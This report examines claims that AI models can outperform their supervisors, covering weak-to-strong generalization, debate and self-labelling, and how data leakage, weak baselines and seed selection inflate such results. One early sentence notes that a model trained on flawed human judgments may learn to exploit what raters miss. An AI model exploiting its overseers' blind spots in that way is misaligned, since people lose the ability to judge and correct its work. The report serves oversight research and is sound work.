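# Data leakage and false positives in claims that AI models outperform their supervisors

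## What it means for a model to outperform its supervisor

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on human judgments. People write answers for it to imitate, or compare two of its answers and mark the better one. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure depends on people being able to tell good work from bad.

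Human supervisors can't always judge a model's work correctly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or even for whether it does what the user wanted. Milder forms of the problem already exist. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) mentions specialist physics questions on which PhD students and PhD holders make errors as much as 40% of the time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained on flawed judgments may also copy mistakes in the demonstrations or learn to exploit whatever the raters fail to notice. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

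Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, therefore look for training methods that produce models better than their supervision. These methods are hard to test because the ideal experiment needs both a model whose work people cannot judge and an answer key for grading that work, and anyone with the key can judge the work. So researchers approximate this experiment by picking tasks with known answers and deliberately supervising the model with something worse than those answers.

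### Four kinds of claim

The best-known stand-in for human oversight of a more capable AI has a weak model train a strong one. Burns and colleagues trained a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task, used it to label examples it had not seen, and then trained a much larger model on these imperfect labels. The small model represents human overseers and the large one a future system that surpasses them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a study in which AI agents searched for better methods, relies on the same analogy. The hope is that pretraining has already given the large model a good grasp of the task, so the weak labels only have to draw that ability out. Getting a model to use knowledge it already has, rather than teaching it something new, is called elicitation. The large model might also learn the small one's mistakes. If it still scores higher than the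 small model that trained it, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues reported in nearly every setting they tried.

Other researchers keep the supervision accurate but limit it to easy tasks. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) took competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5 and trained an evaluator on problems and solutions from levels 1 to 3. They then used it to rank candidate solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5, for which they supplied only the questions. Hase and colleagues found that, on questions ranging from third-grade science to college physics, training on easy data usually gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard data. Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by the recorded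 results of thousands of models, divided each of six datasets into ten bands of difficulty, and trained on one band at a time. Training on one band improved results on neighbouring bands, but the gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, the model sometimes did worse than it had before training.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human ratings of difficulty match model difficulty poorly. If many of the questions that people call easy are hard for models, then some of the apparent transfer from easy to hard in the earlier result came from training on hard questions. This probably doesn't explain all of the transfer, since Hase and colleagues got similar results with one measure of difficulty that they derived from models.

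The boldest claim concerns unsupervised elicitation, in which a model trains on labels it produced itself, without any from humans. The method of Wen and colleagues starts with a few random labels and adds or revises them one at a time, favouring sets in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. People can do most of the tasks they tested, but they chose one at which models are much better than people, which is picking which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The method reached 80%, as good as training on the correct answers, which were known because the bloggers had stated their gender. So correct answers can exist even for a task that people do badly, though such tasks tend to be odd.

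Finally, one can leave the strong model as it is and help the judge. Outperforming then means that the judge does better with help than without it. In debate, a format that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or a model. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case unopposed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution and a second agreed or disagreed with it. The tasks were programming problems and grid puzzles, chosen because a computer can check the verdict. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026)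 found that human judges rose from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after reading a debate, while weaker model judges gave mixed results.

### Measuring the gain

Each of these studies needs ground truth, the labels that the experimenters treat as correct when they score a result. The rest of the vocabulary comes from the weak-to-strong experiments. The weak supervisor is the less capable model or person whose labels train a stronger model, and the strong student is the model that trains on them. To find out how well the student could have done, the experimenters train another copy of the same strong model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues combined the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

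PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 65% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 5 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as true ones would have. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. It exceeds 1 when the student beats the ceiling model, which can happen if training on ground truth was not the best way to train. Sun and colleagues chose not to use a measure of this sort because some of their models did better with easy problems alone than others did with the full range.

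PGR takes the supervisor's score as its zero point, which can make a method look better than it is. Suppose the strong model in the example already scores 70% zero-shot, meaning with no training and no examples. The PGR is still 0.25, even though training on the weak labels has lowered the model's score from 70% to 65%. Hase and colleagues instead put the zero at the untrained strong model's score, because they had seen that model greatly outperform a trained weak one. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, divides the gain from easy training data by the gain from hard training data, with both gains measured from the zero-shot score. On that baseline, the student in the example has recovered −0.5 of the gap.

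The zero-shot score is a baseline, the result of a simpler alternative that a method has to beat before its success is interesting. For judges, the natural baseline is what they believed beforehand. Carro and colleagues asked their judges to choose between a true and a false statement both before and after the debate, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The human judges scored 57.6% after the debate, which is less than eight points better than a coin toss but sixteen points better than their own earlier answers. Using earlier answers as the baseline can also shrink the measured gain. In a version of the test without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 judged 84.9% of cases correctly before the debates and 90.4% after them, a gain of 5.5 points, compared with about 40 over a coin toss.

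### Leakage and false positives

A bad baseline makes a real score look more impressive than it is, while leakage inflates the score itself. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answers that arises from how the data were collected, sampled or processed, and they sort it into eight types. In one of their examples, a study that set out to predict high blood pressure included as an input whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. A model with that input will do very well on old records, but a new patient won't have such a prescription unless someone has already made the diagnosis. The score therefore overstates how well the model would do on the distribution of interest, meaning the cases the claim is about. No general rule can determine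 which inputs are legitimate, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify each input using knowledge of the subject.

The usual protection against leakage is a held-out set, which consists of examples that the researcher sets aside at the start and doesn't use to train the model or choose between versions of it. Organizers of modelling competitions keep these examples from entrants. In most research, though, the person who builds the model also has the entire dataset, and Kapoor and Narayanan trace much leakage to this.

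A reported success is a false positive if it disappears when someone removes the leakage or adds a fair baseline. Kapoor and Narayanan found a clear case in political science. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When the leakage was corrected, the complex models had no substantive advantage.

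The obvious way to look for false positives is to rerun a study, which can mean reproducing it or replicating it. Scientific fields define these terms in contradictory ways, and this report stays close to the definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproduction means running the original code on the original data and getting consistent results. Replication means testing the claim again. The National Academies required a replication to gather its own data, but this report also counts tests that use new code or new models on existing data, because language model researchers share datasets so heavily. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues both reproduced and replicated work on the method that labels its own training data in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They ran the method's official code and separately tried simpler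 methods on the same datasets.

The distinction between reproduction and replication matters because a leaky result will still reproduce, since rerunning the code repeats the leak. (Kapoor and Narayanan avoid this problem by using a broader definition of "reproducible" than the one here, which also requires the analysis to be correct.) Replication is more likely to expose leakage, provided that the second team does not reuse the faulty dataset. A failed replication still needs investigating, because it can also reveal a real source of variation that nobody had noticed.

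### Who holds the answers

A difficulty specific to supervision experiments is that the experimenter has the answers while playing an overseer who does not. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have ground truth for tasks that only superhuman models can do, and that they allowed themselves to use it for scientific and evaluation purposes. Scoring requires true labels, but every further use of them needs a justification. Any use that would be impossible for an overseer of a superhuman model is ground-truth access, and the method's success may depend on it.

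Using true labels to score the finished student or train the ceiling model does no harm as long as the results don't influence the method, because both steps are only measurements. Training the weak supervisor on true labels is also reasonable, since human overseers start with some competence and the small model that stands in for them needs training to gain its own.

A student trained on weak labels often improves at first and then gets worse as it begins to fit its supervisor's errors, so its score depends on when training stops. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the peak raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping at a point chosen with the weak labels. But finding the peak requires true labels, so they called this "cheating" and ruled it out as a method. Shrivastava and colleagues applied the same standard when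 accuracy rose and then fell in their rerun of the self-labelling code. They wrote that reporting the peak accuracy would have been unfair, because one cannot assume that an unsupervised method will have a labelled set good enough to find the peak.

Smaller uses of the true labels are harder to notice. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) barred methods from using any information during training about the proportion of true and false labels, misleading features in the data, or which items had an objective answer. They still used a little information from the true labels. Some of their methods use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An unsupervised probe can separate statements into two groups without indicating which group is the true one, so Canavan and colleagues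 chose whichever option scored better. They also chose which layer of the model to read by its score on one dataset. The first choice uses only one bit of information and probably matters little. It can also be avoided. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, an AI agent faced the same choice and picked the option that agreed more often with the weak supervisor, which a real overseer could also do.

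Data preparation deserves the same suspicion. Burns and colleagues balanced their language tasks so that about half the examples had each label. This is routine, but it requires knowing the labels. An overseer with unchecked computer code cannot balance it this way, because they don't know which code is malicious.

Repeated scoring can also leak information about the labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated against ground truth many times while developing their methods, and they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks as a precaution. Hiding the labels does not fully solve this problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues removed the labels from their agents' workspace and let the agents submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. But the score depends on the labels, so anyone who changes one prediction, resubmits and sees the score rise has learned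 that label.

Label information can also leak into a method after the label column is hidden. The self-labelling researchers found their own results suspiciously good, so they copied a dataset into a new file without its labels and ran the method again, and a co-author replicated the findings with separate code. These are sensible checks against accidentally training on the labels. But Shrivastava and colleagues later pointed out that, for one of the datasets, the rule for which answers contradict each other had been computed from the true labels, so deleting the label column could not remove this leak.

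One source of information about the correct answers is the strong model's pretraining data, which contain a great deal of human writing on the tasks being tested. The experimenter cannot withhold this information, because it is already in the model's weights before the experiment begins. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage, and they think it highly likely that their model's pretraining data included simple science questions like the ones in their tests. Leakage may make human-level ability unusually easy to draw out, whereas a future model's superhuman abilities might appear nowhere in the text it learned from.

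## Audits of published papers in applied machine learning

Researchers who use machine learning to predict diseases, wars or court rulings were finding leakage in one another's papers long before the first weak-to-strong experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan collected these audits from across the sciences. They included only work that uses a model's score as evidence for a scientific claim, and left out research on machine-learning methods, which would include weak-to-strong experiments. But those experiments also use a score to support a larger claim about supervising future models, so the same errors can undermine them.

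### How many papers are affected

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey draws on 22 reviews from 17 fields, in which researchers checked published work in their own discipline. The reviews identified 294 faulty papers in total, and every review included cases of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan present the total as a lower bound because each field has its own words for these mistakes, which made a systematic search impossible. The total is probably also low because most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code, where many errors are found.

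The two have since kept a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which covered 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers when they last updated it in May 2024. In *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, an undergraduate thesis that Narayanan advised, Jerdee (2025) used language models to filter 5 million papers down to 1,000, and reported doubling the number of papers known to be affected, with signs of thousands more. If Jerdee started from the 648, the total is now around 1,300.

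The overall error rate depends on which reviews are included. For 20 of the 41 reviews, the Princeton University table also lists how many papers the reviewers examined. Together, these reviews covered 1,014 papers and found errors in 560, or 55%. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share drops to 48%. The share also varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in one on satellite imaging.

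These audits aren't a random sample of science, because people tend to audit a literature they already suspect. Seven of the 41 entries critique only one paper each. Medicine dominates the list, which Kapoor and Narayanan attribute to medical researchers checking one another more carefully. In their later essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they guess that 650 affected papers is a vast underestimate, because researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the papers they sample. They may well be right, but as Jerdee points out, nobody has robustly measured how common these errors are.

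### The eight types

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into three families, labelled L1 to L3, which divide into eight types. In the L1 family, the test examples influence the model before anyone scores it on them. The crudest case is having no test set (L1.1). The researcher scores the model on the examples it learned from, so a model that has merely memorized them does very well. The oldest review in the Princeton list, from 2001, found this error in all 15 of the family relations papers it covered.

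Leakage can also occur when a researcher preprocesses the whole dataset before splitting it (L1.2). Medical datasets often contain few sick patients, so researchers commonly oversample, adding copies or near-copies of the rare cases. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same patient end up in both the training and test sets.

Choosing the model's inputs using all the data (L1.3) is harder to spot. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 brain measurements from each of 50 people and keeps the 20 that best separate depressed people from healthy ones. With that many candidates, some will separate these 50 people by luck. If the researcher used all 50 people to choose the measurements, the lucky ones will also work on any of the 50 later set aside as the test group, but they will fail on new people. Shim and colleagues traced inflated accuracy in neuropsychiatry to this mistake.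 The last L1 type is duplicates (L1.4), where the same item appears twice in a dataset and one copy ends up in the training set and the other in the test set. The Princeton list has an example from toxicology.

L2 covers illegitimate inputs, such as the blood-pressure drugs mentioned earlier, and has no subtypes. One illegitimate input is enough to cause leakage, even in a model with hundreds of inputs.

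In the L3 family, the test examples are the wrong ones for the claim, even though the model has not seen them. Temporal leakage (L3.1) occurs when a forecasting model trains on data from after the events it is tested on, which a real forecaster could not have. One review found time-related errors in 11 of 58 software engineering papers. Non-independence (L3.2) occurs when test examples are too closely related to training examples. In one study of tissue images, the claim was about detecting gene mutations in new patients, but images from the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets. Non-independence has no general solution, because researchers often don't know which of their examples are related. Proteins, for instance, come in families, and a random split puts members of the same family in both sets.

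The remaining type is sampling bias (L3.3). A study on diagnosing autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than diagnosis in a clinic. Drawing data from a single location can have a similar effect. Models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did not generalize to another's, because the hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways.

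### Civil war prediction

To find out whether the conclusions would have held without the errors, Kapoor and Narayanan redid the analyses in one field, the prediction of civil wars. Political scientists estimate the chance of a war from facts about a country, such as its GDP, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. For decades they used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these inputs into a probability. More recent papers used random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and can fit much more complicated patterns. Several of these papers reported near-perfect predictions.

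Studies in this field usually score models by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which a war began than to a randomly chosen case in which none did. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be useless because wars began in only about 1.6% of the country-years in the main dataset, so a model that always predicted peace would be right about 98.4% of the time.

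Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers. They narrowed these to the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared complete code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals. If four of the 12 papers were picked at random, the chance of picking those four would be 1 in 495. Kapoor and Narayanan knew which papers made the claim and may have looked harder at them, but it's hard to explain the whole pattern that way.

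The errors differed. In a 2016 paper, David Muchlinski and three co-authors imputed missing values, filling gaps in the data with estimates based on the rest of it. They imputed the training and test data together, so information could pass from one to the other. *Do the robot* (Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017) and *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Wang, 2018) incorrectly reused an already imputed dataset. In an article mainly about forecasting Supreme Court decisions, Kaufman, Kraft and Sen gave their model inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

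When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In Wang's paper, the complex model's lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC. Political scientists had designed the logistic models to explain past wars, not to compete with other models. Leakage had inflated the logistic models' scores as well, but the complex models fitted the spurious patterns more easily and so gained more. A leak that affects every model can therefore still produce a false result when a strong model is compared with a weak one.

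The 2016 paper had reported an AUC of 0.91 for random forests, against 0.77 to 0.82 for three logistic models. Before this reanalysis, Wang had noticed that the curve in one figure enclosed an area of about 0.97, not 0.91, and worked out that the figure came from models trained on the entire dataset. Wang redrew it, found that the lead over logistic regression "remains dramatic", and reported an AUC of 0.94 for boosted trees, but this result contained another leak.

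In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg compared a paper on predicting wars with its posted code. The paper described a test on new data, but the code drew 737 of the model's earlier predictions at random and attached them to the new cases. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then trained the model on the original data up to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000. They used a variant of the AUC that is more demanding for rare events. Guessing scores about as high as the share of cases that are wars. The model scored 0.43 on the training data and 0.07 on the later years.

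In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018), the original team of Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues conceded two errors but stood by their conclusion. The figures were wrong, and one team member had posted the wrong code and data, then lost parts of the originals. The team reported that they had rebuilt the test from scratch and got very similar results. They also objected, reasonably, that 1989 is a bad year to split the data because the Cold War was ending. They cited Wang's replication and Colaresi and Mahmood's work as outside support. Kapoor and Narayanan later found leakage in both, so the apparent agreement between the three papers was very weak evidence for the conclusion.

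In *Adventures in Replication*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Gill (2019), acknowledged that its staff had checked the original analysis by rerunning it but had not found the errors.

Apart from leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan found that nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One paper, whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, reported an AUC of 0.85 for its preferred model. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives in the paper. A small test set can therefore produce a false positive even without leakage.

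### Why leakage spreads

Part of the explanation is that scientists, unlike competition entrants, usually have the whole dataset while they build the model. Engineers have a different safeguard, since they can release a model on a small scale to see whether it works, and a rough answer is often good enough for them. A scientist who claims that civil wars are predictable has no product to release, and the claim may depend on a small difference between two scores.

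Reporting standards are also weak. Kapoor and Narayanan found that most papers present no argument that their inputs are legitimate or that their test cases match the claim, and they proposed a questionnaire, the model info sheet, to elicit such arguments. Reviewers seldom have time to check code, and often they don't have access to it. According to *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, authors promised to share data on request in 1,800 papers but did not do so for 93% of them. Many scientists also use off-the-shelf tools without much training in machine learning. Shared datasets don't solve the problem by themselves. Seven of the 22 reviews in the 2023 survey described errors in work on standard datasets, often because nobody had specified how to split the data.

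In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan name hype as the biggest cause. Researchers who expect a model to do well assume a poor score means they made a mistake and keep adjusting the model, but they treat a good score as a discovery when they should check it for leakage. Checking only the disappointing results will produce false positives even if everyone is honest. Later work must then beat the inflated scores, and some frustrated researchers have told Kapoor and Narayanan privately that this makes sound results impossible to publish.

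Publication bias and citation habits make the problem worse. Papers that fail to replicate get more citations than those that replicate, and after a failed replication, only 3% of articles citing the original also cite the failed replication. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that received over 600 citations before anyone found its data leakage.

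These causes are all plausible, but Kapoor and Narayanan did not test them against each other, and they call their point about reporting standards a hypothesis. The civil war papers fit the hype explanation well, but they aren't independent support for it because they are what got Kapoor and Narayanan interested in leakage.

### Limits and disputes

According to Princeton University, no one could have caught the leaks behind the four civil war papers by reading them. Wang found a different fault using only a figure, by comparing two numbers that should have matched. Fazekas and Kovács applied the same idea on a larger scale. Papers often report several mathematically related scores, so an auditor can check whether they could all be true at once. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites their finding that about 30% of 100 highly cited papers contained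 inconsistencies. Such checks are easy to do and catch misreported numbers, but they can miss leakage because a leaky analysis can produce consistent numbers.

Language models make audits harder still, because outsiders often don't know what data a model was trained on. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared patient and slide identifiers to find test cases that were also in the training data of models that answer questions about tissue images. Developers of several models had reported scores on one test set as performance on new cases, although all of its cases were in the models' training data. The comparison found no overlap for other models, but their training data were undisclosed or lacked identifiers, so the result is "a lower bound rather than a certificate of cleanliness".

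The same audit shows how hard it is to tell whether overlap inflated a model's score. One model correctly answered 71.8% of 78 leaked microscopy questions and 64.3% of 14 clean ones. One more correct answer on the clean questions would have nearly closed the gap. The leaked questions may also have been easier.

Counting affected papers does not show how much each error changed the results. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, criticizes Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy on this point, and found that rescaling all the data before the split, the example textbooks stress most, hardly changes the score. Yet imputing training and test data together, a leak of the same type (L1.2), was the error in the 2016 civil war paper, whose main finding did not hold after correction. Knowing a leak's type is therefore not enough to predict how much it affects the results. Kapoor and Narayanan note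 that a paper with such an error may still have reached a true conclusion, though without providing good evidence for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan speak of a "reproducibility crisis" because, they argue, the errors are systemic and no field has a systemic solution. Argamon (2019), in *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning*, had already objected to headlines that blamed machine learning for a crisis in science, and argued that it can be a reliable tool in the hands of rigorous researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan would almost certainly agree that it can be. They say that most of these errors are avoidable but that no researcher is immune, and Narayanan admits to several such failures himself. The evidence that the errors are systemic is strong in fields where researchers have checked for them, but extending the claim of a crisis to science as a whole is an extrapolation.

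Whether sampling bias counts as leakage is also debatable. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier writers did not count it, but they include it because it has the same cause and effect as other leakage. The narrower definition has some merit. Copies of training data in the test set make the score wrong for new cases of any kind, whereas if researchers test a model at only one hospital, the score may be right for that hospital and only a claim about other hospitals fails.

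Under the broader definition, whether an experiment has leakage depends partly on the wording of its claim. In weak-to-strong research, a score could be sound as a finding about the benchmark but leaky if it is presented as evidence about supervising superhuman models.

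## How leakage changes the score in a supervision experiment

The three families of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan describe also apply to supervision experiments if leakage is judged by what the overseer of a superhuman model could know. By that standard, some practices that are acceptable elsewhere in machine learning count as leakage.

### The three families in supervision

In supervision experiments, test examples usually leak into the model (L1) when researchers use true labels to select it. A researcher trains several students that differ in random seed, prompt, stopping point or method, scores each against the true labels and reports the best. The standard remedy in machine learning is to choose the best student on one labelled set, the validation set, and report its score on another. This keeps lucky results during selection from inflating the reported score, but the researcher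 still needs true labels to choose the student. An overseer without them would have to choose some other way and would probably end up with a worse model.

*Weaker Than You Think* (2023) documents this problem in weakly supervised learning, where models train on cheap but unreliable labels. The methods it examined produced models better than their labels only when they had a small validation set of correct labels. Without one, every method did about as well as the weak labels or worse. On most datasets, ordinary training on the validation set could beat the specialised methods once the set contained more than ten examples per class.

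In the L2 family, the illegitimate inputs are usually facts about the labels. Burns and colleagues got some of their best results by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when it disagrees with its supervisor. This term needs a cut-off to turn the student's probabilities into yes or no, and they set it so that exactly half of each batch came out as yes. That suited their data because they had already balanced the labels. The balancing usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings. They note that with unbalanced data, the proportion of yes answers should come from the weak supervisor's predictions, which a real overseer would have.

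The contradiction rule that Shrivastava and colleagues criticized is a subtler case of leakage. One question in the dataset asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, but someone who didn't know this could work out that at most one of them is right. The rule, however, came from the true labels and required all four answers to have the same label. A model that confidently labeled London wrong could therefore label the other three correctly without any information about them.

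L3 leakage, a mismatch between test and claim, arises when researchers test on tasks people can already grade and then draw conclusions about tasks people can't. Handling the data more carefully won't fix this. Researchers can only make the test tasks more like the ones they care about. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets are unrealistically favourable.

### How far each score moves PGR

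In the earlier example, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 65% and the ceiling model 80%, which gives a PGR of 0.25. The table below shows how several errors would change that figure.

| What changes | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 65 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Selection by true labels adds 3 points to the student | 60 | 68 | 80 | 0.40 |
| The ceiling model is undertrained | 60 | 65 | 75 | 0.33 |
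| Selection and an undertrained ceiling | 60 | 68 | 75 | 0.53 |
| Contamination adds 5 points to every model | 65 | 70 | 85 | 0.25 |
| Contamination adds 5 points to the strong model only | 60 | 70 | 85 | 0.40 |

Selection and an undertrained ceiling together more than double PGR, although the student's score rises by only three points. Contamination does not change PGR if it raises all three scores equally, because the increases cancel out, but there is little reason to expect equal increases. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites evidence that the inflation depends on a model's scale, and in these experiments the student and the ceiling are both copies of the larger model.

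Each point added to the student's score raises PGR by 1/gap, where the gap is the ceiling score minus the supervisor score. In the example, this is 0.05. Understating the supervisor's score by one point raises PGR by about (1 − PGR)/gap, or 0.04 in the example, and understating the ceiling by one point raises it by about PGR/gap, or 0.01. Errors in the ceiling therefore matter more as PGR rises. At the 0.97 that Anthropic reported for its automated researchers, a one-point error in the ceiling changes PGR almost as much as a one-point error in the student's score.

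The ceiling is also the score that researchers have the least incentive to get right, since a better ceiling model lowers their PGR. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave their student extra training on the text of conversations, without the human preferences, before it learned from weak labels. This step also helped models trained on true labels, so they gave it to the ceiling model too. PGR still rose by roughly 10% to 20%, though the gain would have looked larger if they had kept the old ceiling.

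It isn't always clear how much training the ceiling model should get. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on true labels improved by about ten points, while the unsupervised methods mostly did not. In the example, raising the ceiling from 80% to 90% would lower PGR from 0.25 to 0.17. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows", but Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs probably teach the model something new. If so, the lower ceiling is right for judging elicitation, though the higher one is still right for deciding whether to pay for human labels.

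PGR can also become meaningless. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid when the supervisor beats the ceiling model. If the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling 68% and the student 66%, the formula divides −4 by −2 and gives a PGR of 2, even though the student is worse than both.

### Measuring from the zero-shot score

PGR also doesn't account for what the strong model could do before training, so it can be positive even when training on the weak labels made the model worse. Something similar happened in the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, where models had to find the best move in a puzzle. Students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model did zero-shot.

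It therefore helps to apply Hase and colleagues' measure to weak labels and report it alongside PGR:

(student score − zero-shot score) / (ceiling score − zero-shot score)

If the strong model in the example scores 66% zero-shot, this companion measure is −1/14, or −0.07. Selection can still inflate it. Three extra percentage points for the student would raise it to 2/14, or 0.14, and make a harmful method look mildly useful.

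The companion measure misleads when the zero-shot score poorly reflects what the model knows. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a 70-billion-parameter model scored notably badly zero-shot on two sets of mathematics problems, which the paper attributes to capabilities the model had not yet fully realized. Starting from such a low score, a student can gain a lot just by learning what an answer should look like. Shrivastava and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by putting examples with random labels in the prompt. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, yet these prompts closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the zero-shot score and the score with many correctly labelled examples, so a student that closes half of that gap may have learned nothing from its supervisor's judgment.

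A random-label baseline is worth adding, but it can't simply replace the zero-shot one, because random labels made the model significantly worse than zero-shot on the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote. The zero-shot result for that task also varies between studies. Wen and colleagues reported about 65% accuracy zero-shot and 80% with true labels, while Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why, though differences in the prompt may be part of the reason. A student at 76% would have closed 73% of the gap between zero-shot and true-label accuracy using Wen and colleagues' figures, but 33% using Shrivastava and colleagues'.

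The zero-shot score can also be too high. Burns and colleagues suspect that seeing similar tasks in pretraining helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If they are right, the companion measure understates the benefit of weak supervision on familiar benchmarks, because on a new task the zero-shot score would fall further than the student's.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) instead compares the student with a strong model trained directly on whatever correct labels are available. Its outperforming ratio is that model's avoidable error divided by the student's. If the ratio is below 1, direct training would have been cheaper and better than weak supervision. This check is useful for anyone who has a few hundred correct labels today. It is less relevant to superhuman models, because the correct labels that train a weak supervisor represent human competence, which nobody can give the student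 directly.

### Noise and selection

PGR is noisy even without leakage, because it is a ratio of differences between imperfectly measured scores. For a student that gets 65% of 1,000 test questions right, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. An error of that size changes PGR by 0.075 when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and by 0.38 when it is 4 points. The supervisor and ceiling scores also have errors, and if all three were independent, the standard error of PGR in the example would be about 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.44. In practice the models usually answer the same questions, which cancels some of the error.

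Published results show the same magnification. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one student's accuracy of 77.5% ± 0.9 points became a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) checked whether 500 mathematics problems were enough for a reliable test and concluded that they were. With 5,000 problems, the supervisor's score fell from 11.4% to 9.34% and the ceiling rose from 19.6% to 20.12%. These scores moved by only a point or two, but a student that scored 15% on both tests would have had a PGR of 0.44 on the smaller one and 0.53 on the larger.

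Reporting only the best result turns this noise into an upward bias. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a student's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reporting the best of ten seeds adds about 2.3 points and raises PGR from 0.25 to about 0.37. Adding the three points shown for selection in the table would take roughly the best of 25 to 30 seeds. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints from a single run should add less, since neighbouring checkpoints tend to make similar predictions.

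Part of the gain from selection is luck with particular test questions and would disappear on new ones. The rest is real, because some seeds produce better models. A second team could confirm that the chosen model is better by testing it on thousands of new questions, but an overseer without true labels would have had no way to choose it.

### How many reported successes are true

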